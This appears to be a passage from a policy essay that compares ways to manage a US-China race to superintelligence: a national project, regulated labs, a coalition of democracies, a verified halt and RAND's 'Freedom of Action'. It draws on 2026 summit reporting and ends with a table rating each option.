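Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the intelligence explosion were very rapid, the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide whom its AGI obeyed. The AGI would soon design a superintelligence, which might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

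Forethought admits this is speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much of it happens inside one project. Other governments might also preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding essential chipmaking parts until the leader shared its model weights.

China would catch up after a modest US win, while an overwhelming win would leave every other country dependent on the goodwill of the American government, and perhaps on that of one president.

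### What would China have to accept?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner has a plan for allies and outsiders. He suggests an inner group that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and core NATO members. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed to develop the bomb together and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent.

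The 1943 Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for an ally. Most members of Congress had never heard of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use, and in 1952 it tested its own bomb. Allies who joined an AI project would therefore want rights that Congress could not cancel with a new law.

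Aschenbrenner would model the US offer to other countries on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that accepted. In return, those countries would give up their own projects, make safety commitments about the AI they used, and accept limits on applications with military uses.

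China would find Aschenbrenner's offer hard to accept. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises China as one of five states that may have nuclear weapons, whereas this offer would place it among the states that must do without. China would also have to trust an American promise. Before the United States had a decisive advantage, China could still hope to catch up and might refuse. Afterwards, it could no longer punish the United States for breaking its word. The best time to negotiate may therefore be while neither country is sure who would win, before the project finishes and perhaps before it starts.

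Sharing civilian technology has risks too. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Several private projects under regulation

The least dramatic alternative is to leave the labs separate and make them safer. The government could help them secure data centres and vet staff. Congress could also require outside tests of the most capable models and give a regulator power to stop a dangerous training run. The companies have already promised such tests, but the law would make them mandatory.

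In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Agreeing on speed would be harder, partly because competitors that slow down together may break antitrust law unless the government approves.

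Regulation does not fully answer Gwern's argument either. If an American company reached superintelligence first, Washington would face the same choices about China, with less control over the system. Regulators might also be too slow, as Aschenbrenner worries. But regulation is easier to reverse than a merger. The government can still combine regulated labs in an emergency, but it would struggle to recreate independent competitors after merging them. The secure buildings and vetted staff would be useful whether or not the labs were merged.

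### A project run by several democracies

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a middle course in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held about 61 per cent of Intelsat at first, under an interim agreement.

The AGI project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to build the system. Members would ban training runs outside the project that use more than 10²⁷ operations, unless the project approved them and could check that the model would not automate AI research. That limit is one two-hundredth the size of the run that Berg and Ho thought a national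 project could manage.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. The other founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed.

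Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key data among the founding countries. The leaders of each founding country would also have a switch that could shut down the data centres. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not tolerate those switches. A milder version would let each country destroy only its own chips.

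This design guards better against abuse of power at home than the national project does, because an American president could not secretly redirect the system without help from abroad. It also makes supply more secure, since ASML is Dutch and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. *AGI and World Government* adds a political argument for a coalition of democracies. In a survey across 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

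China could buy a stake in the multinational project and vote, or stay out and receive a share of the profits if it did not train a rival system. It might still see the project as a bid for Western dominance. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat and in 1971 set up a competing network, Intersputnik, which did little harm. A competing superintelligence project, however, would restart the race.

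MacAskill is only tentatively in favour of his proposal. He worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now gives more weight to two possibilities: that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI controllable. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual proposal.

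### A halt that both sides could check

Under a verified halt, the United States and China would both stop training systems above some limit and let inspectors confirm it. This would directly resolve the trust dilemma if the inspections worked.

That condition is hard to meet. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that when no level of inspection is both enough to reassure one side and safe for the other, the two keep arming even if both would prefer an agreement. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear inspections, because American intelligence used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

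Limited checks have sometimes worked. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each spent 13 years at the gates of one missile factory in the other's country. They examined what came out and did not need to learn how the factories worked.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect than AI in general, partly because the rest of the economy would not depend on them. Inspectors could look for enormous training sites and leave hospitals, banks and most military computers alone. Their argument is plausible for a project like the one Berg and Ho imagined, with 27 million top chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power. It fits today's commercial labs less well, because the chips they use to answer customers' questions can also train new models.

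More efficient training is a bigger problem. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, a run that needs 7.4 gigawatts today would need about 270 megawatts after three years and 30 megawatts, the power of an ordinary data centre, after five (7,400 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 30). Treaty members could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more harmless work. A halt on large runs would probably also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute for experiments, though inspectors could hardly prevent theoretical work.

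A cheater could also divide the work among many sites. With 100 sites, 7.4 gigawatts comes to 74 megawatts each. Harris and Harris's sources thought the links between sites would be too vulnerable, but developers are learning to train models with less communication. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported a method that let eight groups of computers train a language model together while exchanging 500 times less data than usual. The start-up Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a small model across three continents.

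Dispersing the chips hides the buildings but does not reduce the number of chips, so inspectors could count them as they left the few factories that can make them, then check where they went. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of 27 million chips, the missing 270,000 would be far too few for the original project. But if better methods cut the number needed to a third each year, the same run would need only about 110,000 after five years (27 million ÷ 3⁵), and the missing chips would be enough.

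Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore sound for the next few years and weaker after that. Counting chips would also become harder if China learned to make advanced chips without foreign machines. A halt could give researchers time to learn how to control superintelligence and to invent better inspections, but governments could not expect today's inspection methods to make a halt permanent.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

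The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping its development. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he did not want to open up its technology to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying that America led by at least a year, more than the six to eight months that tests suggest.

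Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful even if the race continued, because an accident in one country's labs could harm the other.

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. The next day, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with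 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI, but his wording left its scope unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applies it to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. If it covers only major operations, it may never apply to drones and cyberattacks. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

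Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected. Back in Washington, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported the remark to Chinese readers. The remark is unlikely to have made a promise of American restraint easier for them to believe.

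The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A channel for reporting incidents could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a halt would need a similar channel. But the leaders have announced no limits on what either country may build and no way for one to inspect the other.

### RAND's case for keeping options open

A RAND paper of September 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, declines to choose between these plans yet. It recommends "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now so that the United States can choose later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the seven strategies RAND wants to keep available:

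- **Dominance:** the United States leads and suppresses its rivals. The national project belongs here.
- **Co-development:** an American-led consortium that includes China builds superintelligence under shared control.
- **Preparedness:** countries coordinate informally, test their systems and get ready for accidents.
- **Moratorium:** everyone stops above set limits, with checks.
- **Deterrence:** the United States stops its own most advanced work and uses its power, including force if necessary, to stop everyone else's.
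- **Acceleration:** markets and rapid trial and error produce safety along the way.
- **Continuity of society:** if all else fails, hardened and self-sufficient settlements keep some people alive and free.

The right choice depends on five unknowns: how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can live together stably, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one state can gain a decisive advantage, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme. Dominance makes sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it. If danger is close, RAND favours strategies that buy time.

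To prepare, the government would invest in AI safety, learn more about the most advanced systems at home and abroad, develop ways to check that agreements are being kept, modernise its security agencies and write emergency plans. It would also help citizens and companies cope with disruption. Clark thinks current policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while ignoring its brakes.

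Freedom of Action suits the evidence better than an immediate commitment to the national project, because several of the project's premises are still in doubt. Advocates of the project can object that waiting uses up the American lead. A subtler weakness is that some options expire. Inspectors will find a halt harder to check as training gets cheaper and China makes more of its own chips, whereas the government could still merge the labs in two years. A government that wanted to keep all seven strategies available would therefore have to spend first on inspection, and a president could easily praise flexibility without funding that work.

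Other researchers also look for options between racing and stopping. Frelinger and Mueller propose preparing for hostile AI whoever leads, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive attack with mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Either approach could form part of RAND's plan.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgements about the next few years, and "good" always means the safer or easier outcome. They assume that each option works roughly as its supporters describe. The halt is the hardest to rate. It would prevent accidents best if it held, but it would protect the United States from a Chinese lead only as long as inspectors could catch cheating.

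| Option | Keeping China from dominance | Avoiding war | Avoiding an accident | Limiting power at home | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Fair: a longer lead, unless China responds in kind | Poor: China has the most reason to attack | Fair: one order can stop it, but few outsiders can spot mistakes | Poor: one project, close to the president | Fair: legal with a willing company, but a merger needs Congress |
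| Several private projects under regulation | Fair: keeps today's lead and makes theft harder | Fair: less threatening, though the race continues | Fair: more outside scrutiny, but competition discourages delay | Fair: companies can expose abuses but rarely stop them | Fair: builds on existing promises, but Trump opposes licensing |
| Coalition of democracies | Good: adds allies' chips, money and researchers | Fair: China gets benefits but may still feel threatened | Fair: can pause without a Western rival, though China may not | Fair: allies can block major decisions | Poor: Washington must share control |
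| Verified halt | Good while inspections work, poor if China cheats unseen | Good, unless a dispute over cheating escalates | Good: nobody trains the most dangerous systems | Good: no president or company gets superintelligence | Poor: neither government has agreed to stop or to admit inspectors |
| Freedom of Action | Fair: keeps the lead for now and leaves the project possible | Fair: avoids an open bid for dominance | Fair: pays for safety research but does not stop the labs | Fair: no merger, though security agencies gain power | Good: needs money but no treaty or merger |
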